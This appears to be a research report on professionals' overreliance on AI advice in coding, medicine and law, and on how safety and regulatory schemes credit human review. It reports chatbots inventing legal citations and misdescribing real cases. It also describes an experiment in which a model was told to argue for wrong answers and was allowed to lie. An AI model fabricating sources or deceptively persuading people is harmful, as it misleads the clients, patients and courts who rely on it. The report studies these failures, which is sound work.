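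In *LeTennier*, a New York case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer filed appeal papers with 23 fake citations, many of them after someone had alerted the lawyer to the problem. The lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, but a judge would still have to check all of them to find the false ones. The court was not persuaded and imposed a $5,000 penalty for the AI-related misconduct.

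Penalties also vary from court to court. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, an appeal decided four days earlier, and concludes that courts agree that lawyers must verify AI output but not on how harshly to punish those who don't. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and made each pay $2,500, according to Vaquill. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

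The size of a fine is therefore a poor guide to how careless the original mistake was. It is also hard to tell how well penalties deter other lawyers. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, despite the publicity around *Mata* and a formal warning from the American Bar Association in July 2024. But AI use was also spreading, and the increase might have been larger without the publicity.

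### Rules that require lawyers to certify their citations

Some courts now require lawyers to state explicitly that they have checked their citations. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". This covers misquoted cases as well as invented ones. Other courts have imposed similar duties only on lawyers they have caught submitting fabricated citations. A federal judge in Georgia ordered one lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every document, confirming that he had personally checked each citation and quotation.

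The Fifth Circuit considered but decided against a certification rule for all lawyers who appear before it. US lawyers already certify under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry, so a second certificate mainly serves as a reminder. It could help a lawyer who does not know that AI invents cases, but it would do less for one who signs without reading, as LoDuca did when he swore to the brief in *Mata*. Pfefferkorn supports wider use of declarations but expects some lawyers to sign them and still file false citations.

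Requiring lawyers to attach copies of the cases they cite would force them to do part of the checking. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Shay Elbaum's proposal that anyone citing an unpublished case should attach a copy. Schwartz used ChatGPT to produce fake copies, so a court would also need to specify their source. In *Farris*, the judges required copies from Westlaw or LexisNexis. Such a rule would prevent most invented citations, but a lawyer could still attach a genuine decision without having read it.

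The same newsletter describes Oliver Roberts's proposal that courts report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would give a more complete count of sanctioned lawyers but would still miss errors that nobody notices.

### Tests of AI tools for legal research

Varun Magesh and colleagues measured the tools' own errors more directly in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put legal questions to AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and checked the answers. Like CORA, the dermatology chatbot, these tools use retrieval-augmented generation.

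UNC Law Library reports that such tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers in the study. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the source it cited did not support it. A claim that *Washington* had reversed the increase in sentence would count, although *Washington* is a real case. The range is therefore not the rate at which the tools invented cases.

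Even the lower rate is high for someone who depends on many answers. Suppose a lawyer bases a brief on ten answers, each with a 17% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is:

1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 84%

At a 33% error rate, the chance of at least one error is about 98%. Real briefs may differ because the test questions could be harder than a lawyer's usual ones, and errors may cluster on difficult topics. But the calculation shows why it isn't enough for a lawyer to check an occasional answer.

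Magesh and colleagues measured how often the tools make errors, but not how often lawyers catch them. If the tools lawyers use in practice are wrong anywhere near as often as the ones tested, lawyers must be either catching many errors or filing many that nobody reports. A trial measuring how many planted errors lawyers catch could help show which.

The tools have changed since the study, so these rates may be too high for current versions. Vendors' claims are a weak substitute for newer tests. Charlotin compared the companies' past and present marketing and concluded that most had overstated how well they prevented hallucinations and had later backed away from those claims, at least implicitly (summarised in beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, 2026).

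### Why misdescribed cases are harder to catch

A lawyer can detect an invented case much more quickly than a misleading description of a real one. The table shows the minimum work needed to detect each kind of error.

| Error | Check needed |
|---|---|
| A case and citation that do not exist | Look up the citation |
| An invented case name with a real case's citation | Look up the citation and compare the names |
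| An invented quotation from a real case | Open the decision and search for the words |
| A real case that does not support the claim | Read the relevant parts of the decision |

If a brief cites 30 cases, a lawyer who spends one minute on each could confirm in half an hour that they all exist. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take ten hours. Confirming that the cases exist is so quick that there is little excuse for skipping it, but a lawyer using AI to save time may be reluctant to read them all.

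Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in US court cases. Fabricated citations accounted for 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Misrepresentations are probably more common than this suggests, because people have to read the cited decision to notice one. Lawyers also routinely argue about what a case means, so a judge may mistake a false description for an aggressive argument and not suspect AI.

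Readers who open the source may still miss the error. The dermatologists in Chanda's study often judged that genuine passages supported a chatbot's wrong answer. Lawyers have more practice at reading court decisions closely, but they also want their side's argument to be right.

Automated checkers could reduce the work of checking citations. Charlotin has built one called PelAIkan, which he offers to demonstrate to readers of his database. In a Kansas case, the judge warned a man representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin reports that PelAIkan found at least two invented items and several misrepresentations in the brief. A program can check whether a case exists by looking up its citation in a complete database, but deciding whether the case supports an argument requires interpretation. A checker that uses a language model for this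 may misread the decision in the same way as the model that wrote the brief.

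## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In coding, medicine and law, professionals have accepted wrong advice from a language model while remaining responsible for the result. Experiments outside these fields suggest that lack of knowledge and lack of feedback are important causes. Researchers have tested several remedies, but most either do little or change how much advice people accept, right or wrong.

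### The three fields compared

| | Coding | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical wrong answer | Code that runs but has a security flaw | A plausible diagnosis or treatment that does not suit the patient | An invented case, or a false description of a real one |
| Cost of checking | Seconds for a familiar flaw, hours for a large program | Another question, a test or a look at a guideline | About a minute to look up a case, much longer to read it |
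| Independent answer first? | Seldom when an agent writes the program | Required in some experiments, optional in ordinary work | Lawyers often know the conclusion they want but not which cases support it |
| When the error shows | At once if the program crashes, perhaps only after an attack if it is insecure | Days to years later, or never | Weeks later if an opponent or judge looks up the case, or never |
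| Who else may check | Code reviewers and automatic scanners | Colleagues and pharmacists | Opposing lawyers, judges and their clerks |
| Who is harmed | The software's users and owner | The patient | The client, the opponent and the court |
| Main evidence | Access trials and records of ordinary work | Access trials, planted-error trials and before-and-after studies | Court records and tests of research tools |

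An invented case is the easiest of these errors to detect, because a lawyer can look it up. A developer has to know what to look for to find a security flaw, and a doctor may have no record to consult because nobody yet knows what is wrong with the patient.

In all three fields, the person who decides whether to check the model's advice bears only part of the harm if it is wrong. Lawyers are the most exposed, since a judge can fine them by name.

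### Fluent answers

One possible cause of overreliance is that people mistake a well-written answer for a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models present invented material in the same confident style as facts, so style is a poor guide to accuracy.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's arguments add to the effect of its answer alone. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then received advice on five of the questions and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong.

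The third experiment had 420 psychology students. Some discussed each question with the model for up to five minutes, while others saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer. The last question was always one that the student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and this time the model argued for the wrong answer. 42% of students who talked to the model switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the line, so the share who kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) was 58% with conversation and 83% without it.

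The model's arguments clearly persuaded people, but the experiment cannot show how much its fluent style contributed, because a conversation also contains reasons, replies to objections and sometimes flattery. Jones and colleagues also told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, which an ordinary chatbot's developer would not do.

Conversation also helped students recognise good advice, although it made them more likely to accept wrong answers too. Among students who had no feedback and initially disagreed with the model on the four earlier questions, conversation persuaded 81% when the model was right and 48% when it was wrong. The bare answer persuaded 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong.

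### Checking that does not seem worth the effort

People may also skip a check because they expect to gain little from it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models of reliance in which people consider how likely the system is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A simple version for checking is:

Checking is worthwhile if: chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

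Suppose a developer thinks that 2% of an assistant's programs have a serious flaw, that a review would find half of these flaws, and that each flaw would take ten hours to repair. The expected saving from a review is 0.02 × 0.5 × 600 minutes, or six minutes, so spending ten minutes on one seems wasteful. If each flaw would also waste 100 hours of users' time, the expected saving rises to 66 minutes. The review is then worthwhile overall, but the developer has little personal reason to do it.

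Some experiments support this account. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also cites evidence that people overrely less when checking is more worthwhile. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload was heavy.

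People may also not notice that they lose anything by skipping the check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researching products with a language model tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where its accuracy was low. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, report that these participants found the model more satisfying than a traditional search engine, even when they made less accurate decisions with it.

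The lawyer in *Mata* seems to have misjudged the risk of relying on ChatGPT. He thought it was a search engine, so he had no reason to expect it to invent cases. The effort of checking is a weak explanation for invented citations, because looking up a case takes about a minute and a lawyer who files a false one risks a fine.

### Lack of knowledge

Jones and colleagues tested whether people could tell right advice from wrong. They pooled questions from their four experiments, using only those where the adviser's earlier record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the model was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Among people who were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right.

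This suggests that people who know more about a question judge advice on it better, but their knowledge protected them only partly. The researchers estimated that the model would persuade 82% of people who were initially right and 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, as the Stanford experiment on code assistants showed.

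Professional training can make people more resistant to advice without making them better at telling whether it is right. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave them advice, and the researchers chose the examples so that this advice was right 80% of the time.

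When GPT-4 was wrong, tutors who saw its advice gave the same wrong answer about 70% of the time, compared with 52% when they worked without it. Among non-tutors, the figures were 80% and 54%. Wrong advice therefore increased errors by about 18 percentage points among tutors and 26 among non-tutors. These increases are smaller than the published rates of overreliance because many people make the same mistakes without advice.

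However, tutors were no better at the task without AI, scoring 69.6% compared with 71.4% for non-tutors. Their resistance to wrong advice therefore probably came more from confidence in their own judgement than from greater knowledge. They also overrode correct advice more often than non-tutors and finished with lower scores.

### Long runs of correct advice

A system that is usually right may gradually make people less watchful. Jones and colleagues tested this over a few questions by making the model either right or wrong on all of the first four. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. The table shows how many of those who talked to the model then accepted its wrong advice on the fifth question.

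| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students who had received four wrong answers in a row were about as likely to accept the next answer as students who had received four right ones. The ten-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). With feedback, a record of right answers made students far more likely to accept wrong advice.

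This supports the idea that correct advice lowers vigilance, at least when people can see that it was correct. But the students also learned from the feedback that they had been confidently wrong about two of the first four questions, which may have made them doubt themselves on the fifth. They had also seen only four answers by then, far fewer than a professional receives from a chatbot in a month.

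The first two experiments showed the same effect of feedback when students were unsure of the answer. With feedback, the model persuaded 95% of students after giving four right answers and 61% after giving four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. These rates are high partly because the students were close to guessing, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

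People may trust a model without first seeing a long run of correct advice. In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. After four correct answers, it persuaded 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues concluded that people mostly start with high trust and lose it when they learn of errors.

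This could matter in all three fields, because professionals often do not find out that they accepted wrong advice. A developer sees at once whether a program runs and may trust the assistant more each time it does, without learning whether the code is secure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that doctors often do not learn whether their diagnoses were right. A lawyer who cites an invented case doesn't learn of the mistake if nobody notices it.

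### Which causes the field studies test

The main studies of developers, doctors and lawyers provide limited evidence about these causes. Most measured how well people performed with a tool and did not try to explain why they accepted its mistakes.

Of the factors that might affect overreliance, the user's own knowledge has the most evidence. In Xu's dermatology experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy less than lay people's. In Jost's study, freelancers with more programming experience wrote safer code, but the study did not measure whether experience helped them reject bad suggestions.

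Xu's experiment also tested persuasive wording by showing some participants explanations written by a language model. But the explanations added reasons as well as fluent wording, so it does not isolate the effect of fluency either.

None of the main studies in the three fields varied how much effort a check required or how long the system had been right before it made a mistake. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, but the study had no group that saw errors from the start, so the effect of those ten is unknown. Court records cannot test any of the four explanations, because they have no comparison group and lawyers facing punishment have reason to give a sympathetic account of their mistakes.

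### Warnings

A remedy is most useful if it makes people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. If acceptance of wrong advice falls from 60% to 40% but acceptance of right advice also falls from 80% to 60%, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

General warnings often fail to prevent overreliance. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment they review, people became more sceptical of AI in general but were still influenced by its specific false claims. Jones and colleagues told all participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but many still accepted false answers.

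Warnings about a system's particular weaknesses seem more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them find more of its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. A lawyer might benefit more from learning that a tool often misstates the outcome of real cases than from a notice that it can make mistakes. But someone has to discover the weakness first, and it may change when the company updates the model.

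Another approach is to have the model express doubt in its own reply, for example with "I'm not sure, but". *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that this can reduce reliance on a model's answers. But if a model expresses doubt equally often about right and wrong answers, the doubt won't help people tell them apart.

### Explanations

Explanations often make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 cars with GPT-5.1's verdicts, 12 right and four wrong.

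The simplest display showed only the model's overall verdict. The richest also showed separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications, with a written explanation for each of the three verdicts.

| | Overall verdict only | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

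Participants made more right decisions with the richest display because most of the advice was right, not because they had become better at finding errors. Since they accepted 9.6 points more of the right advice and rejected 8.4 points less of the wrong advice, the effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right:

Change in accuracy = (share right × 9.6) − (share wrong × 8.4)

With 75% of the advice right, this gives a gain of 5.1 points. If less than about 47% of it had been right, the richest display would have lowered accuracy, assuming people responded to it in the same way.

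When the two separate verdicts on a car agreed, showing them reduced how often people rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The overall verdict was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no evidence that the overall verdict was correct. Both separate verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. The estimates for wrong advice are less certain than those for right advice, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts.

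Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Written reasons made participants follow wrong advice more often but also reduced underreliance. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's praise had no significant effect on overreliance.

Sources can help more than explanations. In Kim's experiment, sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. But the dermatologists in Chanda's study often thought that genuine citations supported a wrong answer.

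### Answering first

A system uses cognitive forcing when it makes people stop and think before they can accept its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a common version, in which people must give their own answer before they see the system's.

According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in experiments with single decisions. But in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forms of it failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking. *Is That Clear?* notes that people also give lower ratings to systems that make them deliberate.

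These summaries describe the effect on overreliance but do not report whether people also rejected more correct advice. This is a serious possibility because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. In Bentegeac's kidney trial, doctors answered first and then did not use just over half of the correct suggestions that could have fixed their mistakes. No group saw the suggestions first, so the trial cannot show whether answering first caused this.

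Everett's trial did compare the two orders, but the difference in average scores was too small to show that either is better.

People who answer first can also be swayed by a persuasive argument. Every participant in Jones's experiments had already chosen an answer, and many still abandoned one they had been almost certain was right.

### Systems that abstain

A system can also prevent overreliance by giving no advice when it is likely to be wrong. The benefit depends on how well the system identifies its own mistakes and how people respond to the advice it still gives.

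In an experiment published in October 2026, Wolczynski and colleagues asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half of them received advice on every decision. The researchers told the rest that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and it withheld advice on two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth.

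Everyone received advice for the last two decisions. The 115 people who rated their financial skills highest switched after 53.3% of recommendations from the AI that had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% from the AI that always advised. Everyone else switched slightly less often with the AI that had sometimes abstained (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

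Abstention seems to have kept confident users from tiring of the advice. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance of recommendations from the AI that always advised fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later. With the AI that sometimes abstained, acceptance was 60.6% early and 67.2% later. Confident users also reported less mental effort with the AI that sometimes abstained, but this explained only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

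The experiment did not test whether abstention helps people reject wrong advice, because all the AI's recommendations were sound. The researchers also withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would be designed to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. If confident users became more willing to accept everything the system still recommended, they would also accept more of the wrong advice it failed to withhold.

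A hypothetical example shows when abstention would still reduce harm. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 15 wrong, and its users accept 60% of the wrong answers, making nine mistakes. If it withholds 20 answers, including ten of the wrong ones, five wrong answers remain, and users make four mistakes even if they now accept 80% of them. But if it withholds 20 answers at random, about 12 wrong ones remain, and users who accept 80% of them make about 9.6 mistakes, up from nine. Users must also answer the 20 withheld questions themselves, and they may get some wrong.

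### Where the fields diverge

The evidence of underreliance is strongest in medicine. Doctors in Chanda's and Bentegeac's studies often did not adopt correct answers that could have fixed their mistakes, and Kenyan clinical officers often did not fully follow good advice from an alert. In coding, the main example is a developer who asked Copilot for a security review but did not act on its sound advice.

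Part of this contrast comes from how researchers study each field. The medical researchers often knew the right diagnosis and recorded the doctor's first answer, so they could see when good advice went unused. In an access trial of code assistants, the final score usually doesn't show whether a programmer rejected a good suggestion. A lawyer who ignores a relevant case found by a chatbot is unlikely to appear in court records. Underreliance may therefore be common in coding and law too, especially since Chen's tutors and Wolczynski's confident users were both reluctant to accept good advice.

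Rates of overreliance are also hard to compare across fields. Students in Sandoval's coding experiment accepted 23% of suggestions containing one type of bug, while dermatologists in Chanda's study accepted 35% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own correct ones. The first figure is based on repeated suggestions of a few lines of code and the second on single answers to exam questions, so the difference does not show that developers are more careful than doctors.

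There is no comparable acceptance rate for law. Researchers have counted filings with invented citations and measured how often legal research tools make mistakes, but neither figure shows what share of wrong answers lawyers accept. To measure this, researchers could give lawyers draft briefs with a known mixture of sound citations, invented cases and false descriptions of real cases. The number of errors the lawyers missed would measure overreliance, and the number of sound citations they removed would measure underreliance.

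## What the evidence implies for the risk rating of advisory systems

Safety standards and regulators often require less testing of software that only advises, because a person can catch its mistakes before they cause harm. The experiments on overreliance give some idea of how well people do this. In the dermatology study, doctors who had the right answer switched to the chatbot's wrong one about a third of the time. Their review offered some protection, but it was weak, and none of the rating schemes below measures how well such review works.

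### Control and severity in the US military standard

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the US military's standard for finding and reducing hazards in the systems it buys. For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. They cannot estimate from past records how often a newly written software function will fail, so for software they combine severity with the software control category, which describes how much control the software has over the hazard.

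| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can step in to prevent an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or gives safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent backups |
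| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor gives safety-related information |

An accident is catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The three lower levels of severity are critical, marginal and negligible. Each combination of severity and control has a criticality index from 1 to 5:

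| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the amount of analysis and testing the developers must do. At index 1, they must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

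If a failure could kill someone, autonomous software therefore has an index of 1 and influential software an index of 3. Developers of influential software must still test it in depth, but they do not have to analyse its design or code. For a critical hazard, such as one that could cause permanent partial disability, autonomous software still has an index of 1, but influential software has an index of 4 and needs only safety testing.

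The standard gives no numerical credit for the operator's check, so the software stays in the same category whether the operator catches 99% of its errors or 30%.

A diagnostic chatbot is also hard to categorize. It seems to fit category 4, influential software, because it only gives a doctor information. But that category assumes the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident, and a doctor whose patient has a blood clot in the lung does have to act. Category 3 covers information for critical decisions, but only if the system has several independent backups, and a doctor reading the chatbot's reply is at most one. A strict assessor could therefore argue for category 2 and a lenient one for category 4. If a mistake could be fatal, category 2 would give an index of 1 and category 4 an index of 3.

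Another part of the standard gives less support for relying on people. It ranks ways of reducing risk by how well they work, with designing out the hazard first and warning signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against using only that last group. An instruction to verify a chatbot's output is a procedure, and the 20-hour course that the Lahore doctors took is training, so under the standard neither should be the only protection against a fatal error.

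These categories come from the 2012 text. The current edition is the Air Force's amended *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Slides that the defence industry association NDIA published in 2024 mention 62 gaps that reviewers had found in the standard.

### Medical software that informs, drives or diagnoses

Medical regulators have a similar scheme. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, proposed it in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The scheme sorts software by the state of the patient's condition and by how much the software's information matters to the decision. The IMDRF proposed it as a shared vocabulary, not a binding classification.

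Software matters most when it treats or diagnoses, meaning that someone will act on its information immediately or soon. It matters less when it drives clinical management, for example by helping to decide which test to do next. It matters least when it informs, which JD Supra, a legal publisher, describes as telling health workers about treatment options or gathering relevant data for them. The two factors together place the software in one of four categories. According to the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, the categories reflect how vital accurate information is to avoiding death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health.

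The category depends on how the manufacturer describes the system's intended use. If the manufacturer says a chatbot offers options for a doctor to consider, the chatbot is classed as informing the doctor's decision. In practice, doctors may adopt its first suggestion most of the time, which would make its role closer to diagnosis but wouldn't change the manufacturer's description.

The 2014 document mentions this problem but does not solve it. It lists how much users rely on the output, and how well they can detect errors in it, among the things that can raise or lower the danger to patients. But it states that anything outside the two main factors, though important, does not affect the category. Reliance may count indirectly, because it overlaps with how much the information matters to the decision. The user's ability to detect an error has no obvious place in either factor.

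A later document, IMDRF (2025), describes autonomy in more detail. Software is non-autonomous if the user considers its output when making a decision, and supervised if its output takes effect without approval while someone watches and can intervene. The document also treats wrong, late or missing information as a hazard in itself, and its definition of harm includes making a decision process less effective, even if no patient is injured. By that definition, a chatbot whose advice leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis has done harm even if a colleague corrects the mistake. The document is a guide to describing such risks, and each regulator can apply it to its own categories.

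### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its current reading of that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the US law firm Cooley, describes the resulting split between "device" software, which the FDA regulates, and "non-device" software, which is exempt.

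Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides by two FDA officials, list four criteria that software must meet to be exempt:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
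3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA recommends that the manufacturer meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how it developed and tested the software and what data it used. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify what is unknown.

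The FDA considers automation bias when it applies this criterion. Faruq and Deoras argue that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from a few routine measurements. If the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, it would fail the fourth criterion and the FDA would regulate it.

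Having more time does not remove overreliance, though that reasoning about urgency is plausible. The dermatologists were answering exam questions, not handling emergencies, and the Lahore doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case.

The dermatology study is also a reason to doubt that letting someone review the evidence is enough. Its doctors had to judge every passage the chatbot cited, and still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the passages seemed to support a wrong one. The study did not test the FDA's criterion directly, because the doctors did not receive the explanation of the software's development and testing that the FDA recommends.

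Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts software that offers a list of options, even a ranked one, as supporting a professional's judgement. Software that gives a single answer fails the criterion, although the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This distinction assumes that a list leaves the professional more room to think. In the radiology experiment on the format of advice, however, doctors followed a wrong first entry in a list more than twice as often as a wrong single answer, so a list does not guarantee independent judgement.

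The FDA's exemption can matter more than a low index in the military standard. The military standard still requires analysis and in-depth safety testing for influential software that could contribute to a death, whereas software that meets all four FDA criteria is not a medical device.

### Code assistants and legal chatbots

None of these three schemes rates a lawyer's chatbot or a general code assistant. The IMDRF and FDA schemes cover software with a medical purpose, and the military standard applies when a defence contract requires it. In US federal courts, Rule 11 makes the lawyer responsible for what a filing contains, so a court can punish the lawyer even if nobody has rated the software.

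The military standard can apply to a code assistant indirectly, because the level of rigor it requires depends on what the finished software does, regardless of who or what wrote it. If a developer uses an assistant to write software that controls a weapon with no chance of human intervention, the team must analyse the code. The standard's minimum for an influential function does not include code analysis, so the developer who accepted the assistant's suggestions may be the only person who reads them.

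Companies can also use voluntary schemes, such as the one *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes for organisations that build their own AI agents and assistants. An assessor scores a system from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, such as how much human supervision it has, how many people it could affect and whether anyone can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the system in the highest of three risk tiers.

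Systems that only advise score 1 for authority to act, and systems that need a person's approval for every action score 1 for autonomy. No dimension measures how often the advice is wrong or how often people accept wrong advice.

In the framework's worked example, a medical decision-support system has an average score of 1.42, which would put it in the lowest tier if only the average counted. It is in the highest tier because it handles regulated data, such as patient records. The same system would be in the middle tier if it handled ordinary confidential data, even if its mistakes were just as dangerous. The rating therefore reflects the risk of a privacy breach more than the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

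Liu and colleagues also misreport the research on code assistants. They write that Perry and colleagues showed that developers with AI wrote significantly less secure code, and that Sandoval and colleagues "found similar results". But Sandoval and colleagues concluded that the assistant introduced no new security risks. Liu and colleagues also overstate the Stanford experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which the pooled result narrowly missed significance and most participants were students.

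The mistake does not change any scores, because the framework does not use either study to calculate them. Liu and colleagues also have other reasons to treat coding tools separately, including a finding by Pearce and colleagues that about 40% of the programs Copilot generated in security-relevant scenarios had vulnerabilities. But a risk officer who reads only this summary would think that the two experiments agree when they do not. The 40% figure is also easy to misread, because it measures how often Copilot generated vulnerable code, not how often developers accepted it.

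### Calculating what the human check is worth

The chance that wrong advice causes harm depends on three things:

Probability of harm = probability that the advice is wrong × probability that the person accepts it × probability that no later check catches it

The acceptance rate in this formula must come only from cases where the advice was wrong. The formula also treats every uncaught error as harmful. If only one uncaught error in ten would injure someone, the result should be divided by ten.

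The person's review reduces the number of errors by a factor of one divided by the acceptance rate. The dermatology study gives several possible values, depending on which cases are included:

| Cases in which the chatbot was wrong | Doctor wrong in the end | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 17 of 48 (35%) | 2.8-fold |
| Doctor right at first, citations seemed supportive | 15 of 23 (65%) | 1.5-fold |
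| Doctor right at first, citations did not seem supportive | 2 of 25 (8%) | 12.5-fold |
| All cases, including those where the doctor was wrong at first | 61 of 92 (66%) | 1.5-fold |

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers to doctors who would have been right on their own. If the doctors accept 35% of these answers, a later check that catches 60% of the accepted errors leaves 14. If they accept 65%, the same check leaves 26.

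These factors are uncertain because the samples are small. Chanda and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals that account for each doctor making several decisions. Converted into reductions in errors, these intervals run from about 2.0-fold to 4.6-fold for all 48 cases, and from 1.2-fold to 2.1-fold for the 23 with supportive citations.

The last row of the table matters because a reviewer who does not know the answer is poor at stopping the software's errors. To estimate how many of those errors a doctor will stop, an assessor should use the 1.5-fold figure. The 2.8-fold figure measures only how often doctors keep a right answer that the software contradicts.

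Even a threefold reduction is small by the standards of safety engineering. MIL-STD-882E generally treats an accident as improbable if its chance is below one in a million. If software were wrong once in 1,000 uses and each uncaught error caused an accident, a doctor who caught two-thirds of the errors would reduce the chance of an accident to one in 3,000. To bring it below one in a million, the doctor would have to miss fewer than one error in 1,000. The comparison is rough because the standard describes probability over the life of a piece of equipment rather than per use.

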